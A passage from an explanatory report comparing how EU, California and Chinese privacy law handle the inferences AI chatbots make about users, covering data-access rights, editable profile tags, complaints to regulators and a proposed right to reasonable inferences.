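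The EU's member governments have been more cautious than the Commission. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that their first compromise text appeared to remove the Commission's proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions and to the definition of personal data. The governments agreed on a joint position on October 21, 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data to train AI.

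The position would also make it easier for AI companies to rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful. The German news site netzpolitik.org makes a narrower criticism in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), calling the legal basis shaky but noting that users would keep a right to object. Even on noyb's reading, the change would mainly affect whether a company may process the data, rather than what it must tell users.

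None of this is law yet. The Parliament has to adopt its own position before final negotiations can start, and netzpolitik.org reported in October that the Parliament planned to do so in February. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split in the largest parliamentary group had paused the talks.

### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer", including the consumer's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends. The Act applies to larger businesses and those that handle many people's data.

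Until 2022 it was unclear whether the California Consumer Privacy Act let consumers see inferences that a business had made itself. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, the state's attorney general and one of his deputies concluded that it does (Bonta and Lee, 2022). The business must have derived the inference from information that the act treats as personal, and must use it to build a profile of the consumer (WilmerHale, 2022). Under the opinion, a business that works out a customer's full zip code just to deliver a parcel doesn't have to disclose it. Businesses also need not reveal trade secrets about how they generate inferences (Loeb & Loeb, 2022). The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

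A ChatGPT user in California should be able to get a copy of a stored note saying they put family first, and ask OpenAI to correct it if it is inaccurate. The right to deletion may not apply, because it covers information a business collected from the consumer, which arguably excludes the business's own conclusions. California lets consumers limit many uses of sensitive information, such as their religion, whereas the EU generally requires companies to get explicit consent first. Most people never change a setting, so this difference probably affects more users than any other between the two laws.

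California's new rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use it have until January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. They must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached its result and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. A lender that uses an AI system to reject applicants has to comply. An assistant that suggests a cheaper neighborhood based on an inference about who the user is probably isn't covered, since the user still chooses where to live.

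### China's editable tags

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, come closest to requiring a profile that users can edit. Companies must tell users that they use such algorithms and publish the basic principles. They must also let users turn personalized recommendations off, or offer a version that doesn't target their personal characteristics. If a service uses tags to describe users, it must let them select or delete those tags.

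A tag in a shopping or video app might be "new parent" or "likes basketball". A tag like "puts family duty first" would work much like an entry in an assistant's memory, except that the user would have a legal right to remove it without proving it wrong or giving a reason. The rules don't require companies to let users write their own tags, so they don't guarantee users a declared profile.

The rules were plainly meant for feeds and shopping apps, but their definition of recommendation technology includes algorithms that generate content, so there is a good argument that they cover chatbots. It is less clear what counts as a tag when the system keeps a prose summary. Services able to influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities, which helps the government inspect the algorithms but does not help independent researchers do so.

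| | What users can see | What they can correct | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A general notice, and stored inferences on request | Inaccurate inferences, though probabilities are hard to challenge | Profiling based on consent or, with exceptions, legitimate interest; sensitive traits usually need explicit consent first |
| California | A general notice, and inferences used to build a profile on request | Inaccurate inferences | Some uses of sensitive traits, the sale of data and, from 2027, many significant automated decisions |
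| China | A notice about the algorithm, and the tags attached to them | Tags, by selecting or deleting them | Personalized recommendations altogether |

### Complaints so far

No regulator appears to have ruled on what a chatbot remembers or infers about its own user. European law has still had some effect on chatbot memory. When OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all past chats in April 2025, it initially withheld the feature in the EU, the UK and a few neighboring countries.

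The closest decided case involves Austria's postal service, which used social and demographic data to estimate which political party each resident was likely to favor. One man, who had not consented, was offended by the party it had assigned him and sued for €1,000, although the company had not passed the estimate on. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that people can get compensation for a GDPR breach only if they show that it harmed them, though the harm need not be serious. A chatbot user whom a system had silently assigned to the wrong group would have to discover the assignment and then show that it had harmed them.

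Complaints about chatbots have mostly concerned false statements about people. In 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person. The data was in the model's parameters, which have no separate entry to edit. An inference that exists only while the model writes a reply is even harder to correct.

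### Inferences that nobody stores

Suppose a user who has turned memory off mentions what their relatives expect, and the assistant starts its advice from family duty. The GDPR covers this in principle, because any use of personal data counts as processing, however brief. The company therefore needs a legal basis and a general notice. But if the user asks for a copy of their data after the chat ends, the company can provide only the chat, and there is no inference left to correct or delete.

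The company could also argue that it never profiled anyone, because the cue changed the model's activations, and therefore its answer, without a separate step that evaluated the user. This argument is stronger when the topic of a chat explains the difference in answers better than the user's group does, as in the study of salary advice.

The other two regimes have the same gap. In California, an inference that affects one reply and then disappears is more like a zip code used for a delivery than like a profile, and the act doesn't require businesses to keep information they wouldn't normally keep. Under a 2024 amendment, personal information can exist inside AI systems "capable of outputting" it, which may help with facts a model has memorized but not with a passing inference. In China, users can't delete a tag if none was created, and turning off personalization may not stop a model from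 reacting to cues in the current chat.

These rules can favor the less transparent design. When a system writes "puts family first" in a profile, it creates a record that the user can request and challenge. Another system might infer the same thing from old chats before every reply and affect the user just as much, but the chats would be the only record. Requiring companies to store every inference would close this gap but create enormous files on their users.

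### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford University argue that European law protects the data people hand over much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They call these inferences "economy class" personal data. People's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use are weaker when the data is a prediction or an opinion, even though these conclusions often matter more to them than the raw data.

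Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the underlying data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

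For the guess about family duty, the company would have to justify treating a remark about relatives as evidence of someone's values, show that those values should affect the advice, and report that the guess is wrong a third of the time. The company might find that error rate embarrassing enough to ask the user instead.

But the right might not apply to that guess, because advice is rarely an important decision in the sense they intend. If lawmakers extended it to everyday advice, companies could reasonably object that a language model responds to countless cues and that nobody can list and justify them all beforehand. Checking how often a system guesses religion correctly would also require knowing many users' actual religion, which is itself sensitive data. And a statistically reliable method can still be wrong about the woman who wants advice based on individual choice.

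Some of Wachter and Mittelstadt's criticism is also out of date, because rulings since 2022 protect inferred sensitive traits and the right to an explanation of automated decisions better than they expected. Their demand for evidence of reliability is still useful, and companies can meet it without listing their inferences. Regulators could require companies to test their assistants with matched chats, as outside auditors can, and to publish how much the advice changes between groups and whether it gets worse. These tests can detect the effects of inferences even when no one has stored them.
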